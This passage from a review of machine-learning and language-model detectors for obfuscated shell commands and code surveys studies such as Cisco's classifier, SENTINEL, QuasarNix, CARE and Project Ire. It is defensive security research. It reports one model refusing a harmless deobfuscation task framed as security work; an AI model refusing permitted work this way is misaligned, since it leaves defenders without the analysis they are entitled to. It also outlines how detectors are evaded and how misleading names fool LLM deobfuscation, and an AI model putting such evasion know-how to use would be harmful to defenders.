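Analysts hand-labelled all the commands, about 1,600, to which the model gave a probability of obfuscation above 0.1. Cisco retrained the model on them, this time counting obfuscated but harmless commands as harmless. To avoid overfitting to the 38 malicious commands just found, Cisco added obfuscated commands from the earlier training set, bringing the total to about 1,700. The retrained model then ran on four more days of logs.

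| Alerts | First model, three days | Retrained model, four days |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated and malicious or probably malicious | 38 | 64 |
| Obfuscated and harmless | 148 | 6 |
| Not obfuscated | 583 | 21 |
| Precision for the first row | 5% | 70% |

After retraining, unwanted alerts fell from about 244 a day to 7, while malicious finds rose from about 13 a day to 16. The days compared may have had different numbers of attacks, but the retraining did not improve precision by discarding most of the useful alerts.

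Retraining also changed the model's task from detecting obfuscation to detecting the kinds of obfuscation that analysts had linked to attacks. *ShellForge* (2026) describes the same problem in a detector of webshells, which are scripts that let an intruder control a web server. One version of that detector had an F1 of 0.993 on the standard test but wrongly flagged 86% of 1,090 harmless obfuscated files. Its training data had contained no such files, so it had learned to treat obfuscation as proof of malice.

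Nobody measured the recall of Cisco's model in live traffic. Cisco's estimate of one target per 300,000 commands suggests about 80 targets in the first three days, but that number is too rough to compare with the 38 that were found. Retraining could not correct the model when it confidently scored a target as harmless, because analysts labelled only commands that the model had scored as somewhat suspicious.

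### New commands and familiar techniques

Outrata and colleagues present several commands the model found in live use as evidence that it detects what signatures miss. Some came from Raspberry Robin, a worm that spreads on removable drives, and varied the capitals, spaces or options that published signatures relied on. Another came from the Gamarue worm and used strings shorter than the 10 to 70 characters that a published signature required.

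Cisco had not seen two further commands before and could not match them to any malware. One built the name of a network tool from oddly named variables, and the other joined pieces of a web address. The training settings already included environment variables and string concatenation. The real samples also included white-space insertion. The examples are therefore new instances or combinations of known techniques, not clear cases of a new transformation. They show that the model could recognise these techniques in real attacks as well as in the tools' output.

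The examples also don't show what share of attacks the model detects, because Cisco chose them from commands the model had flagged. A fair comparison with signatures would include attacks that signatures caught and the model missed.

### Learning from another detector's alerts

In *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, Lin, Guo and Chen (2024) pre-trained a larger model on 30 million commands from about 100,000 cloud machines. They then trained a classifier on top of it with labels from a different source, the alerts of a commercial intrusion detector. They tested it on 10 million commands recorded three weeks later.

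With the threshold set low enough for the classifier to catch almost everything the commercial detector had caught, 83.2% of the classifier's additional alerts were real intrusions that the commercial detector had missed. The classifier caught these even though its training labels would have marked similar missed intrusions as harmless.

Lin and colleagues give examples of the model generalising. The commercial detector caught a suspicious encoded command launched through Java but missed a similar one launched through Python, and the model caught both. It also recognised a network tool run with different options. The commands still contained other telltale fragments, so the model did not have to recognise an attack with no familiar text.

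Lin and colleagues estimate that the commercial detector had a recall of 97.4% and their model 100%, but they measured both only on commands that their model had flagged, so it could not have missed any. The estimates are therefore not very informative, although the 97.4% suggests that the model's additional finds were a small share of the total.

When the classifier received three consecutive commands, 99.8% of its top 1,000 additional alerts were correct, compared with 94.9% when it received one. Context can help because an intruder may download a file under an innocent name in one command and run it in the next, and neither command looks very suspicious alone.

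### How tokenization breaks up altered text

A small change to a command can produce a large change in its tokens. Suppose a vocabulary contains "whoami" as one token. If someone inserts a caret to make "who^ami", the tokenizer may output "who", "^", "am" and "i" instead. The model has learned separate associations for each of these four tokens, and few of those associations relate to displaying a user name.

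Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing one character in ordinary text altered about three tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered between one and two. They also compared four models that convert sentences to numbers, all given the same final training. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the model that takes single characters as input kept 70% of its performance, while the three with ordinary tokenizers kept 49–55%. With 10% of words deleted instead, all four kept 85–90%, so the character-based model's advantage was specific to altered characters.

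Character-level input helps a network recognise an obfuscated command because most of the original characters remain in order. In the plain command "whoami", filters three characters wide read "who", "hoa", "oam" and "ami". One caret in the middle leaves "who" and "ami" intact. A caret after every letter leaves none of the four intact, and the network has to learn from examples that carets do not matter. Character-level input reduces the effect of small changes but does not undo them as a normaliser would.

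The choice of tokenizer affects how well a language model handles altered text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on altered questions in five languages. A model that takes single bytes as input lost 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%. On other English noise, such as typing and scanning errors, it lost 14%, which was average.

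Normalisation made the largest single difference in the study. Decorative Unicode characters, which look like ordinary letters but have different codes, cut accuracy by 53% on average. One model's tokenizer converts them to ordinary letters first, and that model lost only 11%. But it cannot tell decorated text from plain text, a distinction that would be useful for detecting obfuscation.

Larger models were only slightly more robust. Altıntaş and colleagues found an average loss of 26% in models with 300 million and 1 billion weights, and 22% in one with 7 billion. These were base models answering simple questions about general knowledge, mathematics and science, so the result may not apply to commands.

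Splitting an obfuscated command into many short tokens can help a model detect the obfuscation. Cisco's tokenizer has a single token for cmd.exe, so a long run of short tokens in its place is unusual. But the short tokens also make it harder to recognise what the command does. This is probably one reason why a small model can detect familiar obfuscation so well while models for detecting malicious commands do poorly on obfuscated ones.

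### Adding characters to BERT

*SENTINEL* uses four parts to detect malicious Windows commands. The first is BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and the second is a network that takes in single characters. The third compares commands from the same hour, and the fourth flags commands unlike the harmless ones in the training data.

Its developers collected 7,049 commands and used 15% of them for validation. They also built two test sets. The first has 100 commands, half from published reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, and half from administrators using the same tools. The second has 250 commands that the developers obfuscated in eight ways.

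| Detector | Validation accuracy | Volt Typhoon test | Obfuscated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.29% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Character network alone | 96.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| BERT with altered training examples | 99.15% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| SENTINEL | 99.43% | 92.0% | 91.2% |

The validation figures are less impressive than they look, because 6,613 of the collected commands were harmless and a program that always answered "harmless" would score 93.8%. The same program would score 50% on the Volt Typhoon test, which had 50 malicious and 50 harmless commands. On that test, BERT caught 29 of the malicious commands and SENTINEL caught 47. Each wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones, so SENTINEL improved only on recall. A false-positive rate of 10% would be unusable in live logs, though the harmless commands in this test were deliberately difficult.

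The obfuscated test is harder to interpret because the developers do not state how many of its commands were malicious. They made the commands from their ordinary test data. If the proportion of malicious commands stayed the same, a program that labels every command harmless would have scored higher than SENTINEL.

Varied training data accounts for more of the gain on obfuscated commands than the new architecture does. Adding altered examples to BERT's training raised its accuracy on these commands by 14 points. The full system scored another 5.2 points higher, a difference of 13 commands out of 250. The 8-point lead that the developers emphasise comes from the Volt Typhoon test, which was not designed to measure obfuscation.

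Removing the character network from SENTINEL lowered its accuracy more than removing any other part did, from 91.6% to 86.0%, apparently averaged over the two special tests. The developers call the drop statistically significant, but they also estimate that the Volt Typhoon test is worth only about 50 independent commands, since many resemble one another. A drop of 5.6 points on 50 commands is about three commands. The complete system's score on that test has a 95% confidence interval of 84.8% to 96.5%, and 24% of the test's malicious commands resemble patterns in the training data.

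Tokenization alone cannot explain BERT's failure. The developers' version converts all text to lower case, so random capitals, one of the eight transformations, should not have affected it. The developers do not report accuracy for each transformation, which would show where character-level input helped. They also do not say whether the altered training examples used the same eight transformations as the test.

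### QuasarNix and the held-back templates

Trizna and colleagues call their system for generating attack commands QuasarNix. The 99.94% recall they reported in December 2024, up from 7.12% without generated variants, came from boosted decision trees rather than a language model. The trees use only which words and punctuation marks occur in a command, not their order.

| Detector | Recall at 1 false positive in 100,000 |
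|---|---|
| Published signatures | 3.37% |
| Transformer, worst version | 0.00% |
| Transformer, best version | 97.40% |
| Convolutional network | 99.59% |
| Boosted decision trees | 99.94% |

A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and a convolutional network applies filters that respond to short sequences. These transformers had only 335,000 weights and were not pre-trained on unlabelled logs, so a pre-trained one might do better than those in the table. Even the worst transformer classified 97.6% of the commands correctly at its ordinary threshold. But a few harmless commands with very high scores are enough to raise the strict threshold above the score of every attack.

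The test had about 235,000 harmless commands, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 allows only two false alarms. It had a similar number of attacks, all from the 30% of templates that Trizna and colleagues had held back. The published list has 37 templates, so about 11 were in the test. The classifier evidently recognised all of them, because missing one entirely would have lowered its recall by roughly nine points.

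The relevant sample size for predicting recall on other attack methods, however, is 11, the number of templates, not 235,000. Even if the templates were a random sample of all such methods, a detector that recognised all 11 could miss about a quarter of the rest. Several templates also make the same connection in PHP and differ mainly in the function that starts the shell, so a random split would put similar templates in both the training and test sets.

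### Robustness before and after adversarial training

Trizna and colleagues next altered the test attacks. They assumed an adversary who cannot see the detector's scores, only guess at its training data. They tried three kinds of change on four detectors:

- **Adding harmless text.** Boosted trees still had an accuracy of at least 93%. The other three detectors did much worse.
- **Rewriting shell syntax.** Boosted trees and the convolutional network fell to 0% when the researchers applied every change.
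- **Both together.** The most robust detector, a simple neural network, still caught only 39% at full strength.

The detector that did best on unaltered attacks fell from 99.94% recall to zero when the commands were rewritten, although the second figure was not measured at the same strict false-positive rate. High recall on held-back templates did not predict recall on rewritten commands.

The trees' reliance on full stops may explain this result. Trizna and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among its inputs, and found that the full stop contributed most to a malicious verdict. Its average contribution was 3.05, more than three times that of the next token. Full stops separate the parts of an internet address, which these attacks normally contain. Rewriting the address without full stops removes much of the evidence, even though the command still connects to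 the same machine.

The researchers then used adversarial training and presented most of the results as curves. They report that added text no longer worked against any of the four detectors, rewriting became impractical, and the combined attack became ineffective. Training against rewriting alone slightly reduced performance on the original test, but training against both rewriting and added text did not.

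These improvements do not extend to every kind of rewriting. Trizna and colleagues describe a defender who does not know the attacker's changes and puts random harmless commands in front of attacks. Against rewriting, however, they trained the detector on partly rewritten commands. They explain that the full stop became less important to the detector after training because one of the changes writes addresses without it. The detector had therefore already seen at least some of the transformations in the test. They acknowledge that other transformations could still evade it, but expect the rules of the shell to limit how many exist.

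Linux's audit log records commands after the shell has processed them, so 11 of the 15 kinds of rewriting that the researchers reviewed do not reach the detector. As with the carets that cmd removes, some normalisation happens without any work by the classifier's developers.

Later work has kept the same approach. Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) again find in the journal version, *Robust Large-Scale Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells via Data Synthesis*, that detectors without adversarial training can be evaded. Trizna (2026) reports in *Behavioral machine learning methods for adversarially robust threat detection at operational constraints* that the adversarially trained classifier operates at a false-positive rate of one in a million or lower. That would be at most 12 false alarms a day on the network with 12 million daily events.

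### Whether generated examples are enumeration by other means

Developers still write lists for these detectors. Cisco's list has 19 tool settings, QuasarNix's has 37 attack templates and a set of alterations, and SENTINEL's has eight transformations for its test. Unlike an entry in a signature file, each entry describes a kind of command, and a program produces the examples. To cover the 2,048 spellings of whoami, a developer has to think only of capitals and carets, and the classifier handles the rest. This saves work, but the developer still has to think of other techniques, such as using environment variables.

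*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* describes a Google system in which an analyst prompts a language model for a classification of attack techniques and a second model checks it for omissions. In the paper's example, the second model flags awk and xterm as missing from a list of programs. The system then generates commands for each branch of the classification, and it produced 20,000 in about 20 minutes.

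Google tested classifiers trained on generated commands against real commands from a year of investigations into reverse shells, the type of attack that QuasarNix detects. The best F1 was 0.83 with 100 generated commands, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 20,000. Training on 70 malicious and 3,500 harmless commands, which an expert had spent several days collecting by hand, gave 0.88. The generated commands evidently covered a broader range than the expert's. But the test commands came from alerts that somebody had investigated, so the test could not include attacks that had gone unnoticed.

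Training on generated data does not always work this well. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) concludes that classifiers trained only on such samples are unreliable on real threats, although they did better on one large malware family. A short command may be easier to imitate than the record of an entire app.

The classifier also seems to add fairly little to the list. In Google's tests, a simple model that counts short sequences of words did as well as language models built to capture a command's meaning. Google attributes this to distinctive fragments that attacks share, which a language model's summary of a long command can blur. The success of QuasarNix's trees, which ignore word order, is consistent with this explanation. Like byte n-grams, such detectors match known fragments in new surroundings but not rewritten fragments.

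Feedback from analysts can extend what a classifier detects after release. Google used a year of distinct commands from its logs to compare a fixed model with one that it retrained every day on the results of investigations. The fixed model found 43 attacks and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained model found the same 43 and another 10, with 30 false alarms. However, analysts investigated only the commands with the highest scores. Before scoring, a loose set of patterns written by a language model had reduced 250 billion events a day to about 70,000, so a command that matched none of the patterns never reached the classifier.

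None of these studies of commands reports leaving one kind of rewriting out of training and measuring recall on it alone. That would directly test whether the models can detect rewriting that isn't on their lists. Cisco, for example, could have trained on 18 of its 19 settings and tested on the remaining one.

Tao and colleagues did something similar with ordinary text, with mixed results. When 10% of characters were changed, a model that compares sentences kept 59% of its performance if it had been trained on altered characters, up from 52%, but this training did not help with missing words. In models that generate text, either of two kinds of noisy training reduced the effect of altered characters on the output from 0.30 to 0.17, where 0 means no change. Their changes were random, whereas an attacker would look for the kind that training had left out.

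## General-purpose language models judging obfuscated commands and code, 2025–2026

The small models trained on command logs learned about obfuscation from lists that their developers wrote. A general-purpose language model learns from much broader text, which covers a large part of the public web, including shell manuals, attack reports and the documentation of obfuscation tools. A defender can give it a command with a short instruction and get a verdict without collecting any labelled examples.

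In a 2026 test, a general-purpose language model caught 98.4% of a set of obfuscated dangerous commands, while a list of regular expressions caught 39.2%. This comparison is little evidence of whether the model understood the commands. Other studies test understanding more directly, and the strongest models of 2026 do very well in them when they have tools and enough time. It is harder to show that anything in these tests was new to the models.

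### Decoding by reading

A language model may notice that a command looks like published attacks, as a smaller classifier does, or it may work out what the command does. If a command stores "who" in one variable and "ami" in another, then runs the two joined together, a model that writes out its reasoning can note both values, join them into `whoami` and judge the result. The model has then normalised the command without being given a rule for variables.

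A language model predicts the result of running code instead of computing it as an emulator does. It therefore doesn't have to run dangerous code or decide when to stop, a problem that troubled the designers of emulators in the 1990s. But it can make a mistake at any step, with no sign of it in the answer. Long, exact calculations are the hardest to predict, which probably explains why language models have done so badly on encrypted code.

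Some systems therefore leave the exact computation to ordinary software. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) describes Google's CASCADE, which uses a Gemini model to find the helper functions that an obfuscator added to JavaScript. The model finds them with 99.56% accuracy, and a compiler then works out the hidden values by rule. Together they succeed on 98.93% of scripts from one standard obfuscation tool. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* reports that Google already uses a deobfuscator of this kind in production.

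People can also check the model's work. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* describes cleaning 830 malicious scripts, 25% of which Revoke-Obfuscation flagged as obfuscated. The rule-based tool PowerDecode reduced that share to 11%. Two junior analysts, helped by a language model, reduced it to 1.5%, or 13 scripts, and a senior researcher checked the results. These figures do not separate the model's contribution from the analysts'.

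### A prompted model and 22 regular expressions

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared detectors for Linux shell commands that AI coding agents are about to run. The simplest detector was a list of 22 regular expressions for destructive commands and data theft. Another was Qwen3-Coder-30B, Alibaba's 30-billion-weight model. The researchers gave it a list of seven kinds of threat and asked for a one-word answer, SAFE or DANGEROUS.

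The researchers also built a static pipeline, which normalises each command before judging it. The pipeline removes wrappers such as a second shell, undoes quoting and escapes, decodes Base64 and fills in variables, all without running anything. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for what the command does (a), which files it touches (b), how well it matches a bank of 139 attack patterns (c) and how suspicious its structure is (d). The total is

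0.3a + 0.3b + 0.3c + 0.1d,

and the pipeline blocks any command with a total of 0.15 or more.

The main test set had 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands, mostly in plain text. The obfuscated set had 50 dangerous commands, each rewritten in five ways.

| Detector | Recall, main set | False-positive rate, main set | Recall, obfuscated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
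| Prompted language model | 67.3% | 11.25% | 98.4% |
| Static pipeline | 75.9% | 1.82% | 91.6% |

The language model missed four of the 250 obfuscated commands. The static pipeline was weakest on escapes and encodings, where it caught 42 of 50 commands and the model caught all 50. An F1 score elsewhere in the paper implies the pipeline's overall recall on this set was closer to 89%, which would still be more than twice that of the regular expressions.

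### Easier commands under the obfuscation

The regular expressions did better on obfuscated commands than on the mostly plain ones, even though rewriting a command can break its match with a fixed pattern and should rarely create one. This is most likely because the 50 commands chosen for obfuscation were more blatant than those in the main set. That would also have helped the language model, whose recall rose by 31 percentage points.

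Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for filtering harmful text, improved even more. It caught 39.6% of the dangerous commands in the main set, while its F1 score on the obfuscated set implies a recall of about 88%. It was not designed for shell commands, so an ability to decode them probably does not explain the difference.

A fair test would compare each obfuscated command with its own plain original. Liu and colleagues do not report how the detectors did on the 50 originals, so their figures cannot show how much obfuscation reduced recall. All 250 versions also come from only those 50 commands, so if the originals were unusually easy to detect, the versions were too.

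### Reading a command or distrusting its appearance

The obfuscated set contains no harmless commands, so a detector that flagged everything with odd spacing or quoting could catch all 250 and beat the language model. Liu and colleagues added 250 harmless commands to this test but did not obfuscate them. The model wrongly flagged 25.2% of them, the static pipeline 13.2% and the regular expressions 0.4%. These rates are probably higher than usual, because nearly a third of the pool the harmless commands came from had been chosen for containing alarming words, such as the name of the program that deletes files.

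The model's answers give no further evidence because they were limited to eight tokens, too few to write out any decoding. Any decoding had to happen inside the network. A better test would apply the same five kinds of rewriting to 50 harmless commands and count how many the model flagged. One version of the webshell detector in *ShellForge* failed this kind of test badly.

Even the static pipeline's recall may depend partly on how commands look. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a command scores 0.18 only because it starts a second shell. That score is enough to block the command, even though the pipeline's other three scores, including the one for attack patterns, are zero. The verdict was right, but many harmless programs also start a second shell.

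The false-positive rate on the main set is too high for a company to rely on this model alone to check its logs. The customers in Cisco's study produced about eight million commands a day. If the model wrongly flagged 11.25% of those, analysts would receive about 900,000 false alarms a day. The model also took 46 milliseconds per command, so judging one day's commands one at a time would take more than four days.

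Consulting the model only about borderline cases is much faster. In the full version of CARE, the static pipeline settled 526 of the 549 commands in the main set and passed the other 23 to the model, which kept the average time to 2.3 milliseconds. False alarms fell from six to three and recall did not change, but a difference of three commands is too small to show a reliable improvement.

### Fifteen models and nineteen transformations

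Research on finding security flaws in code offers more evidence that obfuscation can make a model suspicious without helping it understand. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that built PowerPeeler) tested 15 models on 565 files in four programming languages. Each file contained a known flaw, and GPT-4o rewrote the files with 19 obfuscation techniques. Some changed only names and layout, while others changed how the program stored data or the order in which its parts ran.

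A model passed if it reported the right type of flaw. The next table gives the share of all comparisons in which obfuscation changed the result.

| Language | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so average recall fell by only one to three percentage points. The researchers suggest that some rewriting removed misleading details, such as a reassuring name or comment, so the models' answers depended more on the code itself. Some of the losses and gains may also be noise, since any change in the text can change a borderline answer.

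Virtualisation reduced detection the most. It replaces a program with instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found 29% of the flaws in the C files before virtualisation and 5% afterwards. Its detection rate fell from 24% to 5% in C++, but only from 78% to 74% in Solidity, where the files averaged 35 lines. Mixing two programming languages in one file had the next largest effect. Both techniques require a reader to follow one layer of code to understand another.

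The results were very different when the researchers counted any report of a flaw, even one of the wrong type. Obfuscation then rarely lowered the detection rate and often raised it. Qwen2.5-14B reported some flaw in 39% of the original C files and in 80% of the same files after the names in the code were replaced with meaningless ones. It named the right flaw in 8% of the files before the renaming and 17% after, so about one report in five was correct in both cases.

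Every file in the test had a flaw, so flagging more files could only help a model's score. A test that also included files without flaws would have counted the resulting false alarms. CARE's obfuscated set has the same weakness.

Li and colleagues' results on model size are inconsistent. They report in the main text that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were much less robust and that increasing size beyond that brought little benefit, but in their summary of findings they describe the larger models as less stable. Reasoning models found more flaws in the original code, but in the Qwen and Llama families they also lost more of them after obfuscation, partly because a model can lose only the flaws it had found. Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, on 40 selected files. The agents usually did better than the models alone, though they still had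 trouble with virtualisation.

GPT-4o's rewriting of the files adds some doubt because it could have removed a file's flaw by mistake, in which case a model that reported nothing would have been right.

### How much the models understand

*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max on 100 web attack payloads (text that attackers send to a website) and an obfuscated version of each. All four models detected the obfuscation 98.9% of the time, but they fully identified the technique only 49–59% of the time.

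Their scores for identifying what the attacker wanted fell less, by about 2% for GLM 5.2 and 5% for Kimi K3, with no significant change for the other two. None of the four rated the attacks as significantly more or less severe. A model can evidently identify a payload's purpose without being able to name every trick in it, and for a detector, identifying the purpose matters more.

Translation is a stricter test of understanding, because a program can check the answer. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate short programs into Python and ran the translations. They repeated the test with obfuscated programs, and again after each model had tried to deobfuscate them.

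| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code | Deobfuscated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

The two best models translated obfuscated programs about as well as they translated the originals. One of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, also judged the commands in CARE. Its translation results make it more plausible that it understood many of those commands, although the two tasks differ and it could write much longer answers when translating.

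Deobfuscating the text before judging it helped only one of the seven models. In one case, a model changed where a loop ended while tidying names, so the restored program skipped the last item in a list. A normaliser that follows the programming language's rules does not introduce such errors. Judging the obfuscated text directly seems safer for a capable model than relying on its own reconstruction.

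The obfuscation in this test was fairly mild, as three of the five methods changed only names or layout. The programs also came from 164 well-known public exercises, so the models may have recognised some of them from training.

Smaller models depend more on names. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, asked four models whether statements about the output of Java programs were true. Obfuscation lowered their accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. In one example, a model given a function named binomialCoefficient answered from the well-known formula. When the function's name was obfuscated, it worked through the program line by line and still got the right answer. Directing the models' attention to the lines that affected the output recovered much of the lost accuracy.

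### Names that survive deobfuscation

Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a small physics simulation with wrong names in the code. For example, the repulsion between objects was named "attraction". The model corrected such names when the code was readable. When the code was obfuscated, the model restored it but kept the wrong names in all 12 runs. Lorenzo told the model to check the names in three of the four prompts he used, and in one of them he warned that someone might have chosen the names to mislead.

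In 15 of 17 runs, the model's comments described the operation correctly beside the wrong name, so it had not simply misunderstood the code. When he asked it to write a fresh version of the program instead of deobfuscating the old one, "attraction" remained in only one of five runs. For a second program, which finds routes, the wrong name remained in none of five.

The names were in the code, so a faithful reconstruction should perhaps keep them. Keeping them is dangerous when an analyst or another program relies on the restored code without seeing the comments. A signature would then search text that contains the misleading names. The evidence comes from one author, two programs and essentially one model, and the author scored the comments himself, knowing which names were wrong.

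A model may also refuse the task, which leaves the defender without a verdict. When the prompt presented the work as a security task, the model refused in all five runs, although the simulation contained no malware.

### What a language model has already seen

The developers of a small classifier can keep a kind of obfuscation unseen by leaving it out of the training data. Outsiders cannot do this for a large language model, and even the company that trained it would find it hard to locate every description of that obfuscation in the training text. The appearance of test material in training data is called contamination.

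In CARE, Liu and colleagues kept related commands together when they split the data into tuning and test sets. This was sensible for the static pipeline, whose thresholds they tuned, but it could not control what the language model had seen in training. Of the 220 dangerous commands in the main set, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack tests that began in 2017. The five kinds of obfuscation are also publicly documented, so they are best treated as familiar to the model.

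The model missed about a third of the main set, most of which was public, so contamination does not guarantee a correct answer. But a good score on public material cannot show how the model would handle new material.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, point out that even without an exact copy of a program, a rough idea of what it is for helps a model interpret the rest. In an early version of their test, they had left the internal name of a program's hidden feature as readable text, and a model found the feature by searching for text instead of analysing the code. They removed the name and made their software check for similar leaks.

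Researchers can reduce the problem mainly by writing private test material or by using files that appeared after the model's training ended. A private test stops being private once someone publishes it, and both kinds of material may still use methods described in the model's training data.

### Private programs and the strongest models

Spence and colleagues chose the first way. They spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and 44 methods of protecting programs from analysis. None of the programs came from public code, and more than half of the protections have no public implementation. The models received only the compiled programs and had to work out how the programs behaved. With the malware samples, for example, they had to undo the damage without harming the user's files. The test used 262 versions of the programs, with six tasks for each.

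With their usual safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the versions and Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 26.9%. The protections on the code cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and brought weaker models' averages close to zero. Removing the names of functions and variables also lowered the models' scores considerably. Ordinary compiler optimisation, which has long made code difficult for human analysts, made little difference.

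GPT-6 Astra did far better. With safeguards off and no limit on spending, it succeeded at least once in four attempts 99.2% of the time. The protections hardly lowered its score, though they raised its cost per point by half. For weaker models, each point cost up to 35 times as much on protected programs.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can deal with unfamiliar obfuscation. The protections were new software, so the model could not have memorised them, but many use techniques found in commercial products, so the ideas behind them were not necessarily new. In the terms used for commands, they lie somewhere between new instances and new transformations.

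The result also makes earlier failures a poor guide to current models. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 C functions. The models often misjudged the functions after a compiler had obfuscated them, but newer models have since surpassed all three.

A detector, however, must give one answer, and Spence and colleagues found that choosing the correct solution from several attempts was still difficult. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 70% success rate per attempt would give a 99.2% chance of at least one success in four attempts. The models also started with the information that each program contained something to find, whereas a detector has to clear millions of harmless commands. A company can run a long analysis only on the few items that faster methods have picked out.

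### Project Ire

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, from August 2025, describes tests of a prototype language-model system that judges whether a program is malware without any information about where it came from. The system first identifies the file's type and structure. It then analyzes the program function by function, using decompilers, which turn machine instructions into approximate source code, and other tools. It records the evidence for each conclusion, and a separate tool checks the final report against that record. In one case the checking tool flagged an unsupported claim that some code was meant to hinder analysis.

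The first test used Windows drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. The second used nearly 4,000 files that no other automated system at Microsoft could classify and that were waiting for human experts.

| Test | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Files awaiting experts | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from a public database, so the models may have read about some of them. The files in the second test dated from after the models' training. Contamination could account for part of the fall in recall from 83% to 26%, but so could Microsoft's selection of files that everything else had failed on, and the test cannot separate the two causes. Saul and colleagues found almost no fall when they tried Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour rules on malware from 2026, but they had not limited their samples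 to hard cases and had sandbox reports to work from.

A recall of 26% is still useful on files that would otherwise all go to experts. The precision is less transferable because it depends on the share of files that are malicious. These figures imply that the share was a little over half in the second test. If it had been only 1%, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 6%.

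These results are from 2025 models, and a system built on GPT-6 Astra might do much better. Microsoft's *Project Ire* web page still gives only the driver figures and describes the version for Defender, Microsoft's antivirus, as not yet released.
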